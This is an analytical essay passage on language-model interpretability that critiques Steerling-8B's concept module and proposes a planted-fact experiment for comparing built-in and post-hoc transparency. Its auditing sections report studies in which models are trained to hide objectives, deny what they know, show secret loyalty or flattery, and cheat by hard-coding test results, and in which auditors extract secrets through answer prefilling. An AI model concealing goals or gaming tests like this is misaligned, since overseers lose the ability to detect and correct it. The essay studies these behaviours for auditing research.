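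The idea is older than language models of this size. A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, predicts a list of human concepts from its input and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. In their survey of built-in interpretability, Gao and colleagues explain that such a strict bottleneck can discard information that the list doesn't cover. Later hybrids added a side channel for that information, and CB-LLM brought this design to language models. Backpack language models (2023) instead give every word in the vocabulary several fixed sense vectors and make each prediction from a weighted sum of those vectors. The original bottleneck models and the Backpack models were much smaller than Steerling-8B, and CB-LLM's concepts covered only narrow tasks, such as sorting news stories by subject.

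### Building and checking the concept library

The training text contains more than a trillion tokens, too many to label by hand, so the company built a pipeline called Atlas. It split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks, and a language model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, gave each chunk free-form tags, producing 14 million different tags in all. A clustering algorithm sorted these into 80,000 groups, and the researchers discarded about 17,000 that the language model rated as incoherent. The model then wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each remaining group, and further rounds merged near-duplicates.

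About 33,600 of the final concepts came from this process, and most are subjects, such as areas of law or medicine. The researchers added lists of about 80 tones, 38 demographic references and eight categories relevant to AI alignment. Finally, they trained a smaller classifier on 2.3 million labelled chunks and used it to label the whole corpus, about 11 billion chunks. A language model rated these labels on new text, giving them an average of 2.94 on a five-point scale, where 3 means the concept is moderately present and 2 means it is only tangentially related.

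A language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster, so the researchers also tested the concepts on people. For each concept c, they ranked words w by

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w),

which is how much more common a word is in text labelled with the concept than in text generally. Nine people saw only these word lists, for 100 concepts. In 55% of their responses they recognised a clear concept, in 27% they were unsure, and in 17% they found the list incoherent. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where each name came from. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people averaged 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

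The Atlas names are therefore at least as good as names people came up with themselves. But the study tested how well the names fit labelled text. It didn't use the trained model, so it can't show that a concept inside Steerling-8B means what its name suggests.

### Splitting one score

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. During training, some tokens are hidden behind a mask, and the model learns to restore them. To write, it starts with a block of 64 masked positions, fills them in, and moves on to the next block. For each masked position, a dense transformer with 32 layers produces a vector h. In an ordinary model, the last matrix would turn h directly into a score for every word. Here, a module first splits h into three parts:

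h = k̂ + û + ε

k̂ = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + …

û = u₁U₁ + u₂U₂ + …

Each named concept has a direction K, fixed after training, and an activation k between 0 and 1, which a small network computes from h. The second sum works the same way for 101,196 unnamed concepts, which the model develops during training to cover what the named concepts miss. The residual ε is the rest of h and is unrelated to the residual stream. At each position, the finished model uses only the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest unnamed ones.

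The last matrix is linear, so the score of a word y, whose row in that matrix is W_y, splits in the same way:

score(y) = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

Suppose that h is (2, 0.5) and the row for "goal" is (2, 1), which gives a score of 4.5. Two named concepts and one unnamed concept are active:

| Part | Activation | Direction | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football matches (named) | 0.9 | (1, 1) | 2.7 |
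| Press conferences (named) | 0.5 | (0, −1) | −0.5 |
| Unnamed concept | 0.8 | (1, 0) | 1.6 |
| Residual | – | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.7 |
| **Total** | | | **4.5** |

The parts add up to h exactly, but they would do so with any concepts, because the residual is defined as the remainder. We could split the output of any dense model in this way, using directions from probes or even random ones.

For the same reason, the module passes h on unchanged, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge. If we deleted the module from the finished model, the predictions would stay the same. The concepts affect the predictions only when someone edits them and holds the other parts fixed. Setting "football matches" to zero in this way lowers the score of "goal" from 4.5 to 1.8. If we recalculated the residual after the edit, it would make up the missing 2.7 and return the score to 4.5. The difference between Steerling-8B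 and a dense model with a split added afterwards is therefore how they were trained.

### Training the concepts

The labels record that a concept appears somewhere in a chunk, but not where. Training therefore combines the activations at the masked tokens into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

P(concept in chunk) = 1 − (1 − k at token 1)(1 − k at token 2) …

An activation of 0.1 at each of ten tokens gives 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, which is roughly what a single activation of 0.65 gives, so the label doesn't determine which tokens the model associates with the concept.

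Training also fits the unnamed concepts to the part of h that the correct named concepts don't account for, and it penalises correlation between the named and unnamed parts. It randomly sets some of the residual to zero to discourage the model from relying on it.

The main danger is leakage, in which a concept carries information not covered by its name. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Training the model to predict text well encourages leakage, because the model can activate "sports" slightly more strongly whenever that makes the right pronoun more likely. To limit this, the researchers often replaced the predicted activations with the correct labels during training, so that the directions had to work with the labels alone. They phased out the replacement because the model has no labels when people use it.

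Phasing out the replacement of activations early can weaken the match between concepts and their names without making the model worse at predicting text. In an experiment with smaller models, the researchers kept replacing the activations half the time in one model and phased this out early in another. Both predicted text equally well. A language model then rated how well each concept's name matched the words its direction favours most. The average rating was about 3.7 out of 5 for the first model and 2.6 for the second.

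The penalty on correlation is also incomplete because it detects only linear overlap. If one quantity is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and another is its square, their correlation is zero, even though the first completely determines the second. Madsen and colleagues argue that linear independence is enough to keep the contributions to a score separate. That is reasonable for that purpose, but after someone suppresses a named concept, information about it could still remain in the unnamed ones. The researchers' measure of linear overlap also rose from 1.55 to 2.86 when they trained the model to follow instructions.

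### The cost in performance

The company's central claim is that this transparency reduces performance only slightly, and that the reduction doesn't grow with scale. To test this, the researchers trained small diffusion models and next-token models, with and without the module. They fitted curves in which the loss is proportional to C^−a, where C is the training compute. Adding the module raised a from 0.060 to 0.070 in the next-token models and from 0.053 to 0.072 in the diffusion models.

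The researchers suggest that models with the module appear to improve faster because the module holds back the smallest ones. It makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with a ten-million-parameter backbone, but only 4% in Steerling-8B. This explanation is more plausible than the literal reading of the curves, in which models with the module would eventually overtake the others. If it is right, the curves don't show how much the module reduces a large model's performance.

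Madsen and colleagues say their comparison covers three orders of magnitude of compute. The listed budgets run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations without the module and from 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰ with it. The range reaches three orders of magnitude only if it includes Steerling-8B, which used 7.6 × 10²² operations and has no counterpart without the module. Extrapolating from the small models predicted Steerling-8B's loss fairly well (2.61, compared with an actual 2.72). This shows that the design scales predictably, but it doesn't show that the module adds little to the loss.

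The comparison with other developers' models is less controlled. The base version of Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%, with an overall mean of 57.8%. Steerling-8B was about 11% below that mean in relative terms, close to the 10% that the company reports. The gap was wider after instruction training, at about 26%, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks and five comparable models averaged 45.4%.

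These models date from 2023 to early 2025 and differ in training data and architecture as well as transparency. The results show that a model with a concept module can be useful, but they can't separate any performance loss caused by the module from the effects of less compute or different data.

### The case against post-hoc methods

Madsen and colleagues trace the problems of post-hoc interpretability to ordinary training, which does not require a model to arrange its activations in meaningful parts or to respond sensibly when a researcher removes something. Post-hoc methods assume that this structure exists and try to recover it. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* argues that activations can be split along infinitely many directions, that no ground truth favours one split, and that the resulting ambiguity cannot be removed without strong assumptions.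 In *Interpretable Intelligence*, the company's chief executive, Adebayo (2024), adds that reverse engineering has produced plausible explanations but not reliable control.

As an alternative, Madsen and colleagues define inherent interpretability by five conditions:

| Condition | Requirement | Relevant part of Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The parts named in the explanation help to compute the output | The module before the output |
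| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of an intervention, within a set tolerance | The linear last step |
| Validity | Training prepared the model for that kind of intervention | Masked tokens and practice with steering |
| Interpretation | The names accurately describe what the parts encode | Labelled training text |
| Coverage | The parts account for at least a set share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest | Penalties that discourage use of the residual |

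The first three concern how the explanation accounts for cause and effect, and the last two concern what it means to people. The researchers present this as a guarantee about specific questions, not a claim that the whole model is understandable.

Agreement is the easiest to confirm. According to the table in the example above, removing "football matches" should lower the score by 2.7, and the drop is exactly 2.7 because the last step is linear. This match is guaranteed for edits made in the module, but not for edits in earlier layers, whose effects pass through the rest of the transformer.

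Validity is harder to establish, even for explanations in terms of the prompt. To measure a word's influence, the researchers start with the mask's vector, move it in small steps to the word's vector, and add up the effects on the score. In training, a position holds either the mask or a word, never a blend of the two, so only the ends of this path occur in training, although the researchers say that all of it does.

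The researchers steer Steerling-8B towards a concept by adding that concept's direction to the activations in several layers. When they tried this late in the main training run, about a third of the sampled concepts never became active, however strongly they added the direction. The model's training had not included such additions, so the researchers added four short training phases to train it to respond to them.

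A language model scored the steered text from 0 to 2, once for the presence of the concept and once for quality:

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, before practice | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, final base model | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt, before practice | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |

Steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but produced worse text. A built-in direction for each concept was evidently not enough to make the model easy to control. Suppression has a different weakness: part of the procedure lowers the final scores of words that the concept makes more likely, which can keep those words out of the text without removing the concept from the computation.

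The company's claims about training data have also become more modest. In its release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs said users could trace text to the training data that drove it. Madsen and colleagues claim only that their tool retrieves similar passages, and they say this doesn't establish that those passages influenced the output.

### How much the named concepts carry

To measure coverage, Madsen and colleagues calculate

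share = (|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|),

where each term is a contribution to the score. The average share in the base model was 87.6%. In the "goal" example, the named concepts contribute 2.2 in total, the unnamed one 1.6 and the residual 0.7, so the share is 84%. The named concepts alone account for 49%.

The published figure therefore doesn't show how much of the prediction passes through named concepts. The model has three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones, and explaining their part of the prediction still requires post-hoc interpretability, because no one knows what they mean until someone examines them after training.

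Using absolute values can also hide cancellation. If the named concepts add 10 to a score, the unnamed ones subtract 9 and the residual adds 1, the final score is 2. The residual contributes half of that score, but the named and unnamed concepts together account for 19 of the 20 points in absolute value, so their share is 95%.

Guide Labs reports that removing the residual from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks, which is some direct evidence that the model's performance doesn't depend mostly on it. But the model seems to need the residual during training. A smaller model trained without one levelled off at about 31% accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, compared with 36% for a model that had one.

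This is hard to reconcile with an earlier result from the company. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described a design without a residual and reported almost the same performance with and without the module. The later experiment is a better measure of the residual's importance because it changed only the residual.

The evidence that the named concepts match their names is mixed. The model's error in predicting the labels was only 0.002 per concept, but low error is easy to achieve because nearly all concepts are absent from any given chunk. A predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would score about 0.0023, assuming about eight labels per chunk, the average in the researchers' test of the classifier. A more informative result is the model's AUROC of 0.962 in distinguishing text with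 a given concept from text without it.

Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, which had also written the concepts' names, rated how well each name matched the words its concept's direction favours. The final base model averaged 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means a partial match with many unrelated words and 4 means a good match with minor noise. In the smaller models, both this score and the share improved with more compute, which is encouraging because a larger model could have bypassed the concepts in more ways.

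### Whether a fixed list makes explanations unique

Madsen and colleagues argue that fixing the concepts in advance solves the problem of equally good models having contradictory explanations. Two training runs will still produce different weights, but both models will use the same list of concepts, the same formula for dividing up a score and the same mask to represent a missing word. The researchers call what the models share the interface.

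A shared list of concepts removes some ambiguity. Researchers who train SAEs with different seeds have to work out which latents correspond, whereas "football matches" is the same entry in every Steerling model. The labels also push that concept to activate on the same kinds of text in each model.

But two models with the same interface can still explain the same prediction differently. Suppose "football matches" and "sports leagues" always appear together, each with an activation of 1. They could contribute 2 and 1 respectively to the score of "goal" in one model, and 1 and 2 in another. The predictions and labels are identical, so training favours neither model. As with the constants a and b, the data determine only the sum. Few real concepts overlap this completely, but Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their library contains some overlap and hierarchy.

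The interface also doesn't determine the 101,196 unnamed concepts. Each run learns its own set, with no labels to keep them consistent, so they could vary between seeds as SAE latents do. The residual could vary too. Even the named concepts can change. In the label-replacement experiment, both models used the same list and formula and predicted equally well, but their directions matched the names to very different degrees. That experiment changed the training schedule and not just the seed, so it doesn't measure how much ordinary runs would differ. The researchers base their case for uniqueness on the design, not on a comparison of repeated runs.

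### What happens below the module

The module explains only the last step of the computation. It can show that "football matches" added 2.7 to the score of "goal", but not how 32 dense layers activated the concept. The company's tools can identify which words in the prompt affected the activation, but not the steps in between. To find those steps, researchers would need circuits, probes or another post-hoc method, with their usual ambiguities.

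This limitation is serious because most of the named concepts are topics. A concept's contribution to a word's score is its activation multiplied by a constant. Suppose that at full activation, "multiplication" adds 2 to the score of "56" and 1 to the score of "54". It then raises the score of "56" more than that of "54" both after "7 × 8 =" and after "6 × 9 =", where the answer is 54. The right answer has to come from a particular combination of concepts or from the residual, and the layers below must already have worked it out. An explanation that lists "multiplication" as the main concept would be accurate but reveal little about how the model calculated the answer.

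Outside assessments are scarce. Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* describes an engineer running the released model but does not test its explanations. A sceptical forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, compares the module to an SAE placed before the output. It warns that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions.

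The simplest form of this objection fails because the named concepts contribute to the score, and editing them changes it. But the module passes h on unchanged, so the transformer may already have determined the word before the module represents h in terms of concepts. The concepts would then summarize the choice of word rather than explain why it was made. The company's measurements concern the module's output, so they can't distinguish these possibilities.

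Guide Labs says that post-hoc methods can't remove ambiguity without strong assumptions, and its own solution is to make one before training, the list of concepts. The list depends on the documents in the sample, the language model that tagged them and the thresholds for merging clusters. Science accounts for 38% of the concepts because the training text contains so much of it. A different list would give different explanations, and training wouldn't show which list was closer to how the model works.

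This is acceptable for some purposes, such as when a publisher wants to know which subjects influenced a paragraph and can choose those subjects in advance. It is a greater problem for someone checking a model for hidden aims, because the labels describe what a text is about, not what the model is doing. A "deception" label would mark passages about deception but could miss a passage about cooking in which the model deceives the user.

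## What a fair comparison with built-in transparency would have to show

In most of the cases so far, an explanation passed its method's own test, but so did a rival explanation or a control that should have failed. This matters little for rotated weights, which give the same explanation in other coordinates. Better ablations, harder prompts or longer training removed some of the doubts about circuits and autoencoders, but even an exhaustive search could not single out one circuit in the small XOR network. Models built to be readable have similar problems. Pruning a sparse model can produce a circuit that the full model doesn't use, and Steerling-8B's contributions would add up to the right score whatever concepts its developers had chosen.

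Testing whether built-in transparency is better than post-hoc explanation requires giving both approaches the same task. Showing that post-hoc explanations are ambiguous is not enough, because that evaluates only one of them.

### Nine requirements

The two models need to have about the same loss, because otherwise one could look simpler only because it learned less. A comparison should also report how much compute each model takes to train and run, since models with equal loss can require very different amounts, as happened with the weight-sparse transformers. In their survey of built-in designs, Gao and colleagues describe an "alignment tax" on models whose representations must match human concepts, and readers can't judge whether such a tax is acceptable unless researchers report it.

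A fair comparison should give the dense model the strongest post-hoc tool available. Most comparisons have used only its raw neurons and channels. When Yan and colleagues used better units for the dense model, the sparse model's advantage in circuit size disappeared on two tasks. Since nobody knows in advance which tool is strongest, researchers should test several on practice questions and use only the best one on the scored questions.

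A fair comparison should test both models on the same questions, with the same limits on how many units an explanation may name and how much effort goes into finding it. Mahale's results show how differences in circuit size can mislead. Discovered circuits gave more consistent statements than random circuits of equal size, but random circuits gave the more consistent statements when Mahale pooled all sizes. This happened because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component of the model and always produces the same statement.

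Researchers should use several seeds for both the tool and the model, because autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn quite different latents. When two runs of a tool explain the same model differently, the ambiguity comes from the tool, but explanations of two separately trained models may differ because the models work differently.

Each approach also needs a control that is expected to fail. Partly random autoencoders came close to fully trained ones on several measures, so a post-hoc tool should be compared with a version whose directions are frozen at random values. For a concept model, the equivalent would be an identical model trained on shuffled concept labels.

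Even a tool that beats its baselines may give the wrong explanation, and researchers can't tell unless they know the right one, which they can arrange by planting facts during training. They should also use each explanation to predict the effects of particular interventions on new inputs, and record the predictions before testing them. Many of Drori's pruned circuits would have failed such a test. Mahale did something similar to recording predictions, fixing the thresholds and drafting an abstract for either outcome before the main run.

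The comparison should report how much of the model's behaviour remains unexplained. The explained share published for Steerling-8B includes concepts that nobody has named. A fairer figure would count only parts that someone has described and tested. The comparison should also cover more than one model size, because wider versions of the XOR network had more explanations.

### What the existing comparisons meet

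The table covers OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, the Sparse Transformer with eight active neurons per layer, and Steerling-8B.

| Requirement | Weight-sparse transformers | Sparse Transformer | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal loss and stated cost | Yes | Equal loss, but cost given only in neurons | Only in small models |
| Strongest post-hoc tool for the dense model | No | No | No |
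| Same questions and budget | Yes | For describing neurons, not for circuits | No |
| Several seeds of model and tool | No | Of the tools only | No |
| Random and frozen baselines | No | Random only | No |
| Planted facts | No | No | No |
| Recorded predictions for new inputs | In one case | No | No |
| Unexplained share | Partly | For the sparse model's circuits only | Yes, but unnamed concepts count as explained |
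| More than one size | Yes | For loss, but not for the sparse model's readability | Yes |

None of the three comparisons used planted facts or gave the dense model a strong interpretability tool. Yan and colleagues came closest to providing one, but they had to adjust GPT-2's weights to use their tool.

The Sparse Transformer study has the clearest result on readability. Korznikov and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.82 to 0.91 for the sparse model's AutoInterp score and 0.55 to 0.65 for the dense model with the same loss. A different sample of 100 neurons would probably not reverse this difference, but the intervals don't cover variation between training seeds. The researchers also pushed a neuron that responds to hunger to a strongly negative value, which made the model less likely to continue with "eat" and more likely to continue with unrelated verbs such as "spin". This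 fits the neuron's description and comes close to testing a prediction, but they don't report predicting the size of the change in advance.

### Tests with planted knowledge

The closest existing template for a better comparison is the auditing game, in which one team trains a language model to have a hidden goal or piece of knowledge and another tries to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective. Human auditors can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so later studies have used language models as auditors.

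Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, planted three kinds of secret in language models. One model gave hints about a word such as "gold" but never said it. Another answered as if it knew the user's gender but denied knowing it. A third followed encoded instructions without revealing them. An auditor then tried to guess the secret from a model's answer, with or without extra evidence from a tool.

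White-box tools, which read the model's activations, generally helped the auditor. As a control, the researchers applied the same tools to the original models, before any secret had been planted. The results from those models didn't help the auditor, except slightly with the encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode. The tools were therefore detecting something specific to the planted secrets. But a much simpler black-box method, which uses only the model's text, worked better. When the researchers began the model's answer with words such as "My secret is:", the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on gender and encoded instructions.

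*AuditBench* is larger. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. They planted each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. This gave 56 models. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and finished every run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

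| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and automated prefilling of answers | 51.6% |
| Conversation and automated sampling of user messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation and automated text completion | 58.0% |

The three automated tools are all black-box methods, in which a second language model writes many varied prompts. Whether white-box tools helped depended on how the models were trained. For models trained on documents and trained against confession with the weaker method, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger method, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

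The auditing agent didn't always guess correctly, even with useful evidence. One model was trained to cheat on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. An SAE revealed latents for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Because a low score can be due to the auditor as well as the tool, a comparison between models needs to use the same auditor throughout.

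Researchers are still adding methods. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes one that reveals planted behaviours by fine-tuning on a small, fixed dataset and doesn't require knowledge of what triggers them. The researchers have not yet compared it with other auditing tools.

These games provide controls and known answers, but they don't settle the question about transparency. They use ordinary dense models, and most of them reward an auditor for discovering what the model knows or does, not how it computes it. For example, an auditor can find the secret word "gold" by getting the model to say it, without explaining anything about the model's internals.

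### Whether planted facts are easier to find

One objection is that training can leave obvious traces of whatever researchers plant. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects such as false facts about baking. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the first five tokens of unrelated web text. An agent that received words and text samples derived from this difference identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only question the models, even with ten times as many questions.

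Training a model without unrelated conversations can distort the evaluation of a tool. Cywiński and colleagues trained two kinds of model this way in an earlier draft of their study, and white-box tools looked unrealistically good at finding the secret word. They therefore retrained the models with ten times as much unrelated text as secret-related text.

Adding unrelated text may not be enough. Minder and colleagues found that even a small amount greatly reduced the traces, but Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, mixed equal amounts of planted and unrelated data and got inconsistent results. They tested activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In eight comparisons, the oracles' accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and barely changed in four.

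They also showed that the training method affects how easily auditors find a quirk, even when the resulting behaviour is about equally strong. They planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in models with about a billion parameters. Auditors using activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained on it directly, but 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. The quirk was also usually among the hardest to find when the researchers added it during one of the original training stages. A tool's score on one planted model is therefore a poor predictor of its score on another with the same quirk.

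Behaviours that nobody planted may be harder still. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviours in ordinary models and tested their causes by editing the prompt. Gemma-3-27B, for example, misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 answers. After they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model did so in only one of 30.

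An agent then had to predict whether a given edit would change a behaviour. Three activation-based tools, including SAEs, gave it no advantage over reading the conversation alone. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted quirk stands out because it is unrelated to the prompt, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt. The tools often showed both the cause and the behaviour but rarely the link between them. The two kinds of test also measure different things, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of planting a quirk.

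Planted facts can still resemble genuine ones. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B by training it on synthetic documents. Including true facts made it harder for a probe to succeed merely by detecting that a fact had been planted. The probes detected most of the false facts, but not the most plausible ones. They missed every false claim about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events.

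The objection is therefore strong against facts added by narrow fine-tuning, but weaker against plausible facts mixed in throughout training. It may also matter less in a comparison, since planted facts could be easier to find in both models. But the advantage might be larger in a sparse model, which might devote one of its thousands of spare neurons to an invented name, while a dense model spreads the name over many. A fair test should include some natural regularities as a check.

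### A minimal experiment

The Sparse Transformer and the dense model that matches its loss on children's stories already provide a suitable pair. Both are small enough to train repeatedly from scratch, so the planted facts can be in the training text from the beginning. There would then be no earlier version of the model to subtract, and it was this subtraction that made the fine-tuned models so easy to read.

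Researchers would invent 200 characters and give each one a home village and a favourite food. Velda, for example, lives in Orrin and eats plums there. For half the pairs of character and village, the food depends on the character, who eats it everywhere, and for the rest it depends on the village, where every visitor eats it. The training stories would include enough journeys for the model to learn which rule applies. These journeys would involve only extra characters and villages with no food of their own, so the rules would never conflict.

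The stories should state each fact in many ways. *The Future of Facts* (2026) does this with invented entities, such as a medicine called Hoibalbali, and tests the model with question formats that never appear in training. Some pairs should appear in only ten stories and others in a thousand, because autoencoders recover rare features least consistently.

The auditor would see only sentences in which Velda is at home. Both rules predict "plums" there, so the auditor would have to determine from the model's internals whether the name or the village matters. Guessing would be right half the time. The researchers would know the answer from sentences about journeys, which they would keep from the auditor. Before the audit, they would use these sentences to find and replace any of the 200 pairs that either model had failed to learn.

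One language-model agent would audit both models, using 40 pairs for practice and 160 for scoring. For each pair, it could name at most ten units and generate a fixed amount of text. It could read weights and activations but not write new sentences about the scored pairs or alter activations on them. Karvonen and colleagues impose a similar restriction because an auditor that can intervene could run the experiment whose result it is meant to predict.

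For the dense model, the researchers would test transcoders and parameter decomposition on the practice pairs, then use the better one on the scored pairs. For the sparse model, the agent would use the model's own neurons. The researchers would also apply the tool chosen for the dense model to the sparse model, to separate weaknesses of the tool from properties of the dense model. The baselines would be an agent that sees only the sentences, a version of the tool with frozen random directions, and the same audit on models trained without the planted facts.

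Training each design with five seeds and running each tool with three seeds on every model would let researchers measure both kinds of disagreement. Repeating this with models about ten times larger would bring the total to 20 trained models with planted facts, not counting the baselines. That number is realistic, since Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 small models. The researchers would report the compute used for every model and tool.

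The experiment would have three main measures:

- **Recovery** is the share of the 160 pairs for which the agent identifies the right rule.
- **Agreement** is the share of pairs for which two runs give the same answer. Two runs that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs if their errors were unrelated, so only agreement above that level suggests that they find the same evidence or make the same mistakes.
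- **Prediction error** is the average of |predicted change − measured change| in the probability of the food. The agent would predict the effect of sending the character to another village and of removing the units it named. If it predicts a drop of 0.6 and the measured drop is 0.2, the error is 0.4. A useful explanation should do better than always predicting the average change from the practice pairs.

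The researchers would also report how much of the probability of "plums" remains when they remove the named units. Removing the 11-neuron circuit for "eat" left about a fifth of that word's probability, so other parts of the model also contributed to that answer.

With 160 pairs, a recovery score of 80% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. A difference of ten points between two conditions would be larger than chance alone would usually produce, and it should appear at both model sizes before anyone relies on it. The results would then have these interpretations:

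| Dense model with tool | Sparse model with its neurons | Sparse model with the same tool | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | High | Favours built-in transparency, because the tool works but the dense model is harder to read |
| Low | High | Low | The sparse model is easier to read today, but a better tool might close the gap |
| High | High | High or low | Favours post-hoc methods if the dense model and its tool cost less |
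| High | Low | High or low | Favours post-hoc methods |
| Low | Low | High or low | Favours neither |

A high score should count only if it beats the baselines and the agent also makes good predictions. If the agent identifies the right rule but can't predict what happens when Velda leaves Orrin, it may have relied on a clue that has little to do with the model's computation. If agreement is high but recovery is low, the tool is consistently wrong, which repeated runs alone would not reveal.

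To check whether planting the facts affects the result, the researchers would add to the comparison about 50 regularities that already occur in the stories. They would establish the causes of these regularities by editing prompts, as Karvonen and colleagues did. If the sparse model did better only on the planted facts, its advantage might come from how it stores invented names.

A concept model would need a different version of the experiment because its developers choose the concepts in advance. If they had included both Velda and Orrin, the test would mainly show whether the model had learned its labels. If they had included neither, the facts would have to pass through the unnamed concepts or the residual. The developers could instead include the names and villages for half the pairs. Comparing the two halves would show how much worse the model's explanations become when its developers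 didn't anticipate what the auditor needs to know.
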